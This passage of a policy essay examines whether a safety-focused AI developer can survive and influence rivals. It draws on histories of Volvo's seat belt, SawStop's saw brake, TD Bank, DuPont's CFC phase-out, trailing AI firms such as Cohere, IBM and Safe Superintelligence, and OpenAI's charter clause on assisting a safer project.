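Marram could claim only part of that reduction. Suppose the law had a 30% chance of passing without Marram and a 40% chance with it, perhaps because Marram's testimony won over a few legislators. Marram would have raised the chance of the five-point reduction by 10 percentage points, so *q* − *p* would be half a percentage point. That could happen even if Marram were a year behind the frontier and closed soon after the vote.

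Laws have limited reach. Californian fines mean little to a Chinese developer that doesn't do business in the state, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that commits to little can comply easily. Congress could also override the state laws, and a company with enough influence in Washington could help it do so.

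## Safety-branded firms in other industries

Claims about how a careful AI developer influences others through example, customers or law are still mostly forecasts. In older industries, enough time has passed to compare how a careful firm fared with what happened to the harm it was trying to prevent. Volvo built a reputation on safe cars, and the toolmaker SawStop on a saw that stops when it touches skin. Toronto-Dominion (TD), a Canadian bank, avoided the kind of lending that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

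### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo's cars of the late 1950s had anchor points for a single diagonal belt, whose buckle sat level with the ribs and could injure the organs beneath. In 1958 the company hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats. His three-point belt crosses both the hips and the chest, and a driver can fasten it with one hand. Volvo introduced it on its Nordic models in 1959 and fitted it to the front seats of all its cars from 1963, according to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*. Volvo also let other carmakers use the patent for free.

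Volvo gave up the income it could have earned by licensing its seat belt, though nobody knows how much. The company had to persuade even its own customers to wear it, because they had found earlier belts awkward and not very protective.

In 1967 Bohlin presented an analysis of 28,000 accidents and claimed that the seat belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. Kahane, a former analyst at the US road safety agency, later estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that it cut drivers' deaths by 42% in one type of frontal crash. The figures measure different things, but a firm that sells safety has a reason to prefer the higher one.

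Volvo still makes cars, but it is no longer independent. Its parent group kept the truck business and sold the car business to Ford in 1999, and Ford sold it to the Chinese group Geely in 2010. Geely still controls it (cash.ch, *Autobauer Volvo schreibt rote Zahlen und baut Tausende Stellen ab*, 2026). The company sold 710,042 cars in 2025 (Volvo Cars, *Sales volumes*), about 1% of the world market.

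Volvo Cars made an operating loss of 5.6 billion Swedish kronor in the third quarter of 2026 and announced about 2,500 job cuts. It blamed Chinese competition, American tariffs and the end of American incentives for electric cars (Volvo Cars, 2026). The loss is therefore poor evidence on whether safety is profitable. Volvo's seat belt stopped setting it apart once every rival had one, which was bound to happen after the company gave the design away.

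Kahane estimated that vehicle safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, of which seat belts of all kinds, including simple lap belts, saved 329,715. His estimate compares actual deaths with how many people would have died if cars had kept their 1960 equipment and nobody had worn a belt.

| Year | American lives saved by car safety equipment | Situation at the time |
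| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 115 | A few people wear lap belts |
| 1968 | 816 | The first federal safety standards take effect |
| 1984 | 4,835 | States begin to make people wear belts |
| 1988 | 11,292 | Many states have such laws |
| 2012 | 27,621 | 86% of people wear belts |

Germany's experience was similar. DPMA's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article from the German patent office, reports that the law required belts in new cars from 1974 and their use from 1976. Only about 60% of people wore them until August 1984, when police could begin fining people 40 marks for not doing so, and the share then rose above 90%. In Sweden, more than three-quarters of new cars already had belts of some kind by 1961, so a home market that admired Volvo may have needed less legal pressure.

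The belt spread because other carmakers could copy a good design without paying for it, and because governments then made them fit belts and made drivers wear them. Lemelson-MIT credits Bohlin's 1967 paper with helping to inspire the American rule on fitting belts. But the first federal standards took effect on 1 January 1968, so officials had probably drafted much of them before he presented the paper.

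How much credit Volvo deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Seat belts had existed for more than 50 years when Bohlin designed his, and another three-point design preceded it. Kahane estimates that all car safety equipment saved about 730 American lives from 1960 to 1964 and about 41,000 from 1984 to 1988. If Volvo only brought a good belt to market a few years before somebody else would have, its early influence was small. But if its belt made the later laws possible, because drivers would not have tolerated a worse one, its influence was very large.

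### SawStop's saw

Stephen Gass, a physicist, patent attorney and hobby woodworker, invented a safety system for table saws in 1999. It detects contact between the blade and skin, slams a block of aluminium into the blade to stop it, and drops the blade below the table. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that Gass offered the system to the established makers, who thought it too expensive and feared lawsuits if it failed. The article's writer owns a saw with the system.

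The makers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute, also objects to the terms. Its *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* alleges that SawStop demanded 8% of the retail price of every saw using the technology. At that rate, a maker would have owed $48 on a $600 saw, before paying for the brake. Gass set up his own company instead, and the saw reached American shops in 2004.

SawStop came to lead its class of the table saw market and sold to schools, professional workshops and amateurs who could afford it. The German owner of the toolmaker Festool bought the company in July 2017. But most table saw sales were outside SawStop's class. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) that small portable saws made up about 79% of sales, with prices starting at $129. SawStop resembles the craft brewers in Carroll's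 theory of resource partitioning, which make a good living at the edge of a market that larger firms dominate.

Table-saw injuries hardly changed between 2010 and 2021. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that American emergency departments treated 30,100 people for contact with a saw blade in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. The figure reached 34,600 in 2020, but the commission found no significant trend over the period in total injuries, injuries per saw in use, or amputations.

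A closer study counted about 2,800 amputations in 2017, nearly eight a day. CPSC reported that an earlier study of 2007 and 2008 had found about 11 a day. The apparent drop comes from comparing two separate surveys, and the yearly figures since 2010 don't confirm it.

SawStop claims more than 10,000 "finger saves" in the two decades since its first sale. Emergency departments probably treated about 600,000 blade injuries in that time, so the saves equal less than 2% of that number. If the claim is right, thousands of people still kept their fingers.

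In April 2003, before their company had sold a saw, Gass and his partners asked the CPSC to require such protection on all table saws. Gass also gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators, hoping for a state law, but it did not pass. In 2015 and 2016, the standards body UL voted on adding a similar requirement to its voluntary standard, and both votes failed.

In 2017 the CPSC proposed a rule, revised in 2023, that would have required saws to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, moved into the spinning blade at one metre per second. The commission expected the rule to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. It noted that injuries had not visibly fallen since an industry standard began requiring better blade guards in 2010, partly because users removed the guards.

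Opponents of the rule also had serious arguments. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, warned in *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that the rule would drive most or all small makers out of the market. Larger makers said it would make cheap saws unaffordable for most people. Some buyers might then have turned to older saws or to other tools with their own dangers.

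On 20 August 2025 the commission, under new leadership, announced that it would drop the proposal. CPSC (2025) quotes its acting chairman as refusing to hand "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The agency later listed the decision among its achievements, saying it had prevented a table-saw monopoly. The withdrawal became formal on 29 September 2025, leaving the United States without such a rule 22 years after the petition. According to the Federal Register (2025), any new attempt would have to begin with a new proposal.

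SawStop's patents strengthened its opponents' argument about monopoly. In 2015 the toolmaker Bosch had a competing saw, the REAXX, that used airbag technology to drop the blade. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which in January 2017 barred Bosch from importing the saw. The safety commission's tests had found the two saws about equally good, with the REAXX cutting the test probe by 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres and SawStop's by 1.5 to 2.8.

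SawStop, a careful firm, had kept a comparable safety device out of American workshops. In February 2024, it offered to share one remaining key patent, but only if the government adopted the proposed rule.

Volvo could more easily afford to be generous with its patent because it made its money from cars, whereas Gass had nothing to sell except the brake. Without patent protection, he might never have found the money to make a saw, and Bosch might never have felt any need to respond to it. SawStop's example had some effect on the expensive end of the market. Felder, an Austrian maker, now sells a saw that retracts the blade before contact, with prices starting at $14,998, according to Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market*.

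The two patent decisions are relevant to what a firm like Marram should do with a cheaper safety filter. It could keep the method secret as a selling point for hospitals, or publish it so that the leading developers can use it. Secrecy would help Marram survive, but it might remove most of the influence that survival was meant to bring.

### Banks that stayed out of subprime

Before 2008, banks made large numbers of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records. Investment banks bundled them into *structured products*, securities that divide the borrowers' payments into slices with different levels of risk. Banks around the world bought these securities, often with borrowed money, and lost heavily when house prices fell.

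TD left the business in 2005. Its chief executive, W. Edmund Clark, told the US Senate that the bank had not been comfortable with the risks (*Testimony of W Edmund Clark*, 2009). TD made no subprime loans in the United States and lent through its own staff rather than commissioned salespeople. TD has also said that it couldn't properly see how the products would benefit customers. The market was booming at the time, and according to American Banker's *Lifetime Achievement Honoree*, Clark took some criticism for giving up the income.

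By May 2009 Canadian banks had written down about C$18 billion, almost none of it at TD. TD was one of three banks on the New York Stock Exchange with Moody's top rating, and the fifth largest bank in North America by market value. In 2011 it earned a record C$6.05 billion, and its earnings had grown by an average of 18% a year since Clark took over in 2002, according to Bangor Daily News' *Build banks around customers not traders, TD Bank chief says* (2012). Meanwhile, Bank of America was considering putting Countrywide, the subprime lender it had bought in 2008, into bankruptcy.

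IR Impact's *Outgoing TD Bank CEO Ed Clark on being an investor favorite* (2014) reports that by the end of 2013 TD had nearly $900 billion in assets and had overtaken Royal Bank of Canada as the country's largest bank. A careful firm can therefore grow into a national leader, though caution was only part of the reason, because much of TD's growth came from buying banks in the United States. TD's caution also didn't extend to every danger. In October 2024 its American subsidiaries pleaded guilty to offences including conspiracy to launder money, and the group agreed to pay about $3 billion.

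The financial crisis happened despite TD's caution. In April 2009 the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks and other financial institutions worldwide would write down about $4.1 trillion by the end of 2010. Canadian banks lost C$18 billion, well under 1% of that estimate, so the world's losses would have been almost the same if all of them had followed TD's example. Unemployment in the United States reached 10% in October 2009. In Canada, where no bank needed a bailout, it rose from about 6% to more than 8%, and some of the people who lost their jobs must have been TD's customers.

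Before the crisis, TD had almost no influence on other banks. They could see that it had left the market, but they kept trading the same securities. Investors who had wanted structured products from TD could buy them elsewhere.

Its influence came afterwards, when the Senate invited Clark to a hearing on what American regulators could learn from abroad. He gave much of the credit to Canadian rules. A bank there couldn't lend more than 80% of a home's value unless the loan was insured, and a single regulator supervised all the large banks. The government had also bought mortgages from the banks during the crisis to keep them supplied with cash. He warned against exaggerating Canada's success and declined to advise the Americans on designing their system.

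The international banking rules agreed in 2010 added a limit on a bank's total borrowing, and Canada already had a similar one. That influence came from a regulator and would probably have been much the same if TD had never existed. The outcome partly matches the hope that lawmakers will look for a careful example after a disaster, but they looked too late to prevent this one.

### Harm to buyers and harm to outsiders

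A saw with a brake protects whoever uses it, whatever other toolmakers do. If a careful firm serves 5% of the people at risk and removes 80% of the danger to each of them, total harm falls by 4%, even if no rival copies anything. In markets like this, a careful firm's survival has some value by itself, and that value grows with its sales.

TD's customers received part of this benefit, because their bank stayed sound and kept lending to them. But no bank could protect its customers from a recession, which affects people through their employers, their pensions and the price of their homes. Someone who had chosen TD for its caution was about as likely to lose a job as a neighbour who used another Canadian bank.

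Outsiders can still gain from a small firm's care when the harm consists of many separate accidents. Better brakes protect pedestrians, who can't choose which cars they encounter, and each car with better brakes reduces deaths whatever other cars do. Kahane counts about 2,900 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists among the 613,501 people saved, or roughly one in 200. His study mainly covers equipment meant for people inside the car, so it doesn't measure everything carmakers could have done for those outside. A financial crisis, by contrast, is a single event with many contributors, and removing one of them may not prevent it.

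AI can harm a developer's own customers, and it can also harm people who never use that developer's products. Marram's careful testing helps the hospitals it serves, as the seat belt helped Volvo's drivers, and the benefit grows as more hospitals sign up. But it makes those hospitals no safer than any others against a weakest-link risk such as an engineered disease, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

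This difference also affects what customers will pay for. A carpenter may pay extra to protect his own fingers. Few people would accept a lower interest rate on their savings to make a worldwide crisis slightly less likely, because they would bear the whole cost and receive a tiny share of the benefit. A developer that sells safety will therefore be under commercial pressure to spend its safety budget on the risks its buyers can see. It could, for example, become the most trusted supplier of hospital software while doing little about catastrophic risk.

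Some safety spending both satisfies customers and reduces catastrophic risk. A bank that wants a supplier whose systems resist intruders is also paying for security that makes model weights harder to steal. Whether the customers Marram attracts through its reputation fund any reduction in catastrophic risk depends on how much of its safety work serves both purposes. Outsiders could estimate this overlap by sorting the company's safety budget into work that customers requested and work that no customer requested.

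### A leader that changed its industry

The chemical company DuPont helped reduce the harm its whole industry did to outsiders. It was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, with about a quarter of world production. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people everywhere from ultraviolet light.

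DuPont resisted regulation of CFCs for more than a decade. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and the next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to cut production. In March 1988, after a scientific panel had confirmed damage to the ozone layer, the company promised to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out in developed countries by 2000. By 2010 the world had almost stopped making the gases, and scientists now expect most of the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century.

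DuPont remained a large company and sold substitutes for the CFCs it had given up. Its 1988 promise to stop making them mattered partly because it was the largest producer. Once it had said it would manage without CFCs, other makers could no longer plausibly argue that the industry couldn't. A firm with 1% of the market might have made the same promise without attracting much notice, and it would have had fewer replacements to offer.

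This supports the view that a careful company should stay at the front if it can. But DuPont was hardly careful between 1974 and 1986, and it had a commercial reason to welcome a treaty that pushed customers towards products it was well placed to sell. It also promised to stop only after governments had agreed to cuts. Most of the reduction came from the treaty, which bound even firms that cared nothing about ozone. Anyone who uses DuPont as a model for a leading AI developer has to account for the years when it used its influence as market leader to delay action.

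### Limits of the comparison

Four cases can't show how often careful firms survive or how often their rivals follow them. People remember Volvo because it lasted and its seat belt worked. A firm that spent money on safety, lost its customers and closed would probably have left few records. The carmaker Tucker advertised safety features in the late 1940s and closed after building about 50 cars, but its failure is hard to interpret because a fraud investigation probably hurt it more than its safety features did.

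The cases also differ in price and politics, and there are too few of them to separate those effects from the effect of the patent. Volvo opened its seat belt patent and the belt spread, while SawStop defended its own and the saw brake didn't. But a belt is cheap and reusable, whereas SawStop's system usually ruins the blade when it works, and the user also needs a new brake cartridge. Governments were creating road safety agencies in the 1960s, while the American safety commission dropped the saw rule under leaders who wanted fewer regulations.

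These histories also don't show what would have happened in the same industry without its careful firm. Guesses about what would have happened if Bohlin had stayed at the aircraft maker instead of joining Volvo range from a slightly later seat belt to a much later seat belt law. Researchers could do better by listing every firm in several industries that adopted a costly safety measure before its rivals, including the firms that failed, and recording how long the rivals took to follow. They would need to make the list before looking at the outcomes.

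Even a good list of safety-branded firms would be little help in predicting how quickly AI safeguards would spread. The three-point seat belt went on sale in 1959, but the largest gains in American belt use came in the second half of the 1980s. During those years, regulators could learn from accidents that killed tens of thousands of people annually on American roads. The Consumer Product Safety Commission likewise had about 30,000 table saw injuries a year to learn from. An AI catastrophe might come without such warnings, and the best AI models change every few months, so a safeguard that took 25 years to become normal would arrive far too late.

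## AI developers that left the frontier or never sought it

The AI industry is too young to have a company that has survived for decades on a reputation for safety, as Volvo has, but some AI companies already compete on trust without having the most capable models. Cohere, Aleph Alpha and IBM offer their customers privacy and control. Safe Superintelligence promised at its founding to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

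### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, was once Germany's best hope of a rival to OpenAI. In late 2023 it announced more than $500 million of new funding, part of it in research and licensing commitments. In September 2024 it stopped competing to build ever-larger models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, no longer saw a viable business in a purely European language model, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. The company turned to software that let customers plug in other developers' models. Andrulis had to step down as chief executive in October 2025. By then the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets and more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, had gained more say in how the company was run.

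The Toronto company Cohere never announced that it was leaving the frontier. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, still says that customers want "frontier AI that's powerful enough to compete" (ITPro, *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*). But Cohere designs its models to be cheap to run. It advertised Command A, released in March 2025, as needing only two graphics chips when comparable models could need 32.

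Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that Cohere would take over Aleph Alpha, and they signed the agreement in September. They value the combined company at about $20 billion, while investors had valued Cohere alone at just under $7 billion in 2025. Aleph Alpha's shareholders will receive one Cohere share for every nine of their own. The Schwarz Group is putting in about $600 million and will host the models on its cloud service. The German government plans to be a major early customer and to favour such suppliers in its purchasing. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of 2026.

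Cohere reported annualised revenue of about $240 million at the end of 2025, about 1.5% of what Anthropic took in during just the first half of 2026. That has been enough for Cohere to survive commercially so far, with help from investors and two friendly governments. Aleph Alpha does not meet the definition because it is giving up its independence, though its customers will still have a supplier.

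No leading developer is known to have changed how it builds or releases models because of either company. The closest case is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Cohere's research arm and several universities, which showed that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before launching Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed some of the findings but agreed to change how often they showed each model to users. This made the ranking fairer but had little to do with preventing catastrophe.

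### IBM

IBM has built its Granite models since 2023 without trying to match the leaders. Most are small, and anyone can download and use them. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gives economic reasons for not competing at the frontier. In late 2025 he estimated that 100 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $8 trillion and would have to earn about $800 billion a year just to cover the interest. He also put the chance that today's methods would lead to human-level AI at 1% or less, which would mean IBM gives up little by staying behind.

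Granite doesn't have to support itself. IBM's total revenue in 2025 was about $67.5 billion, mostly from other software, consulting and mainframe computers, and the company doesn't report what Granite earns. IBM's survival is therefore almost no evidence of whether a developer can survive by selling only trusted models.

In December 2025 IBM scored highest, with 95 out of 100, in a Stanford-led index of how much developers disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 40, which suggests that IBM's openness did not put pressure on its rivals, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions. No leading developer is known to have copied IBM's practice. IBM has instead moved towards the leaders, and in October 2025 it agreed to build Claude into some of its own software.

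### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, so that sales would never put pressure on its safety work. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. SSI was therefore trying to overtake the frontier without competing in the market first.

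By April 2025 SSI had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion although it had no revenue. Meta tried and failed to buy it that year, then hired Daniel Gross, one of SSI's founders. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something earlier after all. He said superintelligence could take a long time and people would benefit from seeing powerful AI for themselves.

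SSI is the only one of the four founded to prevent a catastrophe. But investors provide all its funding, so it can't show whether customers will pay for caution. By the time of that interview it had released no model and published almost no research, which left its rivals little to copy. It has had no documented effect on them.

### What buyers mean by trust

Cohere's and Aleph Alpha's customers usually mean control when they talk about trust. In ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, describes customers who refuse to leave control of their AI to one provider or one country. Cohere (2026) promised "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" when it signed the agreement. Customers have good reason to want control, since a German ministry that depended on Anthropic's newest models would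 have lost its supplier overnight under the American order of June 2026.

The features that win a buyer's trust vary widely in how much they reduce catastrophic risk. A model that could help someone design a disease, for example, would be just as dangerous on a server in Heidelberg as on one in Virginia.

| What the seller offers | What the buyer fears | Effect on catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
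| A model on the customer's own servers | A supplier or foreign government reading its data or cutting it off | None, or harmful, because the developer can't see misuse or withdraw the model |
| Protection against copyright claims | A lawsuit | None |
| A detailed account of the training data | Hidden bias or stolen material | Small, because outsiders can check for dangerous biology texts |
| Strong defences against intruders | Theft of records | Some, because the same defences protect the weights |

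Cohere and IBM were among the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish policies on severe risks. Cohere's policy, published in February 2025, concentrates on harm in business use, such as insecure computer code and unlawful discrimination. That focus may be sensible for a company whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Aleph Alpha ran short of money for larger models, and IBM thought such models were a bad investment. There is no sign that safety costs put either company, or Cohere, behind.

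These companies are therefore imperfect examples of a careful developer that fell behind. They show that a trailing developer can find customers, but not whether customers would stay with one that had spent its money on preventing a catastrophe.

### What a trailing firm could hold in reserve

A firm without influence today might still matter later, because it keeps together people, chips and experience that a careful leading developer or a government could need in an emergency. The combined Cohere will have more than 1,000 staff, some of whom know how to train large models.

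Staff are the easiest resource for a trailing developer to lose. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection, a developer that had been building ever-larger models, along with most of its employees, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection survived and began selling to businesses, but the team that could have returned to the frontier now worked for Microsoft. SSI had a smaller loss of the same kind when Gross left for Meta. By the time of an emergency, a trailing firm's best people might already have left for whichever leading developer paid most, whether or not that developer was careful.

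A trailing firm keeps its computing power but has little of it. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the Schwarz Group's $600 million would last 12 days, and everything SSI had raised by 2025 would last two months. Sutskever argues that the real gap is smaller because the leaders use much of their computing to serve customers. He is partly right, but SSI's money would still cover only about three months of Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude.

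A rich company that has fallen only slightly behind can return to the frontier. In August 2026 Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI "fell behind where we wanted to be" on pre-training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). The company closed side projects, including its video app Sora, to concentrate on catching up, and by November it was again selling one of the strongest models. Its annualised revenue was about $40 billion, more than 150 times what Cohere reported at the end of 2025. Aleph Alpha has also kept building models since it left the race, but ITPro quotes Scheer describing them as specialised models for governments and regulated industries.

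A trailing firm could be more useful as a substitute. Suppose a government wants to suspend a leader's model after a serious accident, but hospitals across the country use that model to write discharge letters. Suspending it is much easier if they can switch to Marram. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic partly because other suppliers were willing to replace it. Marram could provide this benefit just by surviving, without persuading its rivals of anything, but it would need enough chips to take on the new customers. If it served 2% of hospitals and could double its capacity within a month, most of the others would still have no replacement.

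### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company can also promise in advance to put its reserves at a more careful leader's disposal. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it undertook to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project under three conditions:

- The project shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously.
- It is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
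- It would get there before OpenAI.

OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Its reason was that it feared the last stage of development would become a race that left too little time for precautions.

The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether a rival meets the conditions. It also does not specify whether assistance means lending staff, handing over chips or sharing model weights. A later paragraph contains the familiar argument that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

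There is no public record of OpenAI using the clause. It came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its board had just dismissed Altman and asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic, partly to persuade him to take over as chief executive. The Information reported that the idea didn't get very far. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever recalled in testimony made public two years later that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement". Neither account connects the talks with the charter. The clause would hardly have applied anyway, since OpenAI had the stronger model at the time.

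#### The clause since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

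That quotation comes from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group, which campaigned against the original restructuring plan, was pleased that OpenAI had renewed its promise, but pointed out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The memorandum also lists changes that OpenAI must report to the attorney general 21 days in advance, such as a change to its mission, but the list does not include rewriting the charter.

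Another part of the memorandum could strengthen the clause. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. If helping a rival to avoid a race counts as a safety decision, the directors could not refuse merely because it would cost investors money. OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

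In April 2026 Altman published five new principles for OpenAI, none of which was to step aside for a safer project. The charter, which contains that commitment, was still on OpenAI's website in August, so *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) went too far in telling Euronews readers that OpenAI would no longer make way for such a project. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment than stepping aside, because companies can cooperate for a while and all stay in the race.

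The new principles seem to have taken over in practice. In June OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five principles guide its work. In September Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm in its first annual report that it still holds to the clause, and to describe how it would carry the clause out.

#### Why the clause is hard to trigger

Suppose each of two close rivals thinks it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The clause might then require each to assist the other, but neither steps aside because each expects to be first. The clause works best when one company is clearly ahead, but by then the other's withdrawal achieves less, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes more care only if its closest rival drops out.

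Assistance would also take time to arrange. Cohere and Aleph Alpha expected their merger to take about eight months from announcement to completion, even though both companies are small and two governments supported it. That would be a third of the two years in OpenAI's suggested trigger. Competition authorities would probably scrutinize an agreement between two leading developers much more closely.

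Marram could write a better clause. It could ask an independent body to judge which leader is careful, list the staff and chips it would hand over, and put the promise in its certificate of incorporation. It would have less to lose than OpenAI by keeping the promise, but its help would also be worth less. Suppose there were a 20% chance that a careful leader would ever need Marram's help, a 50% chance that the help would then arrive in time, and a one percentage point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if it did. The clause would lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points, or by less if the leader could have hired Marram's staff anyway.
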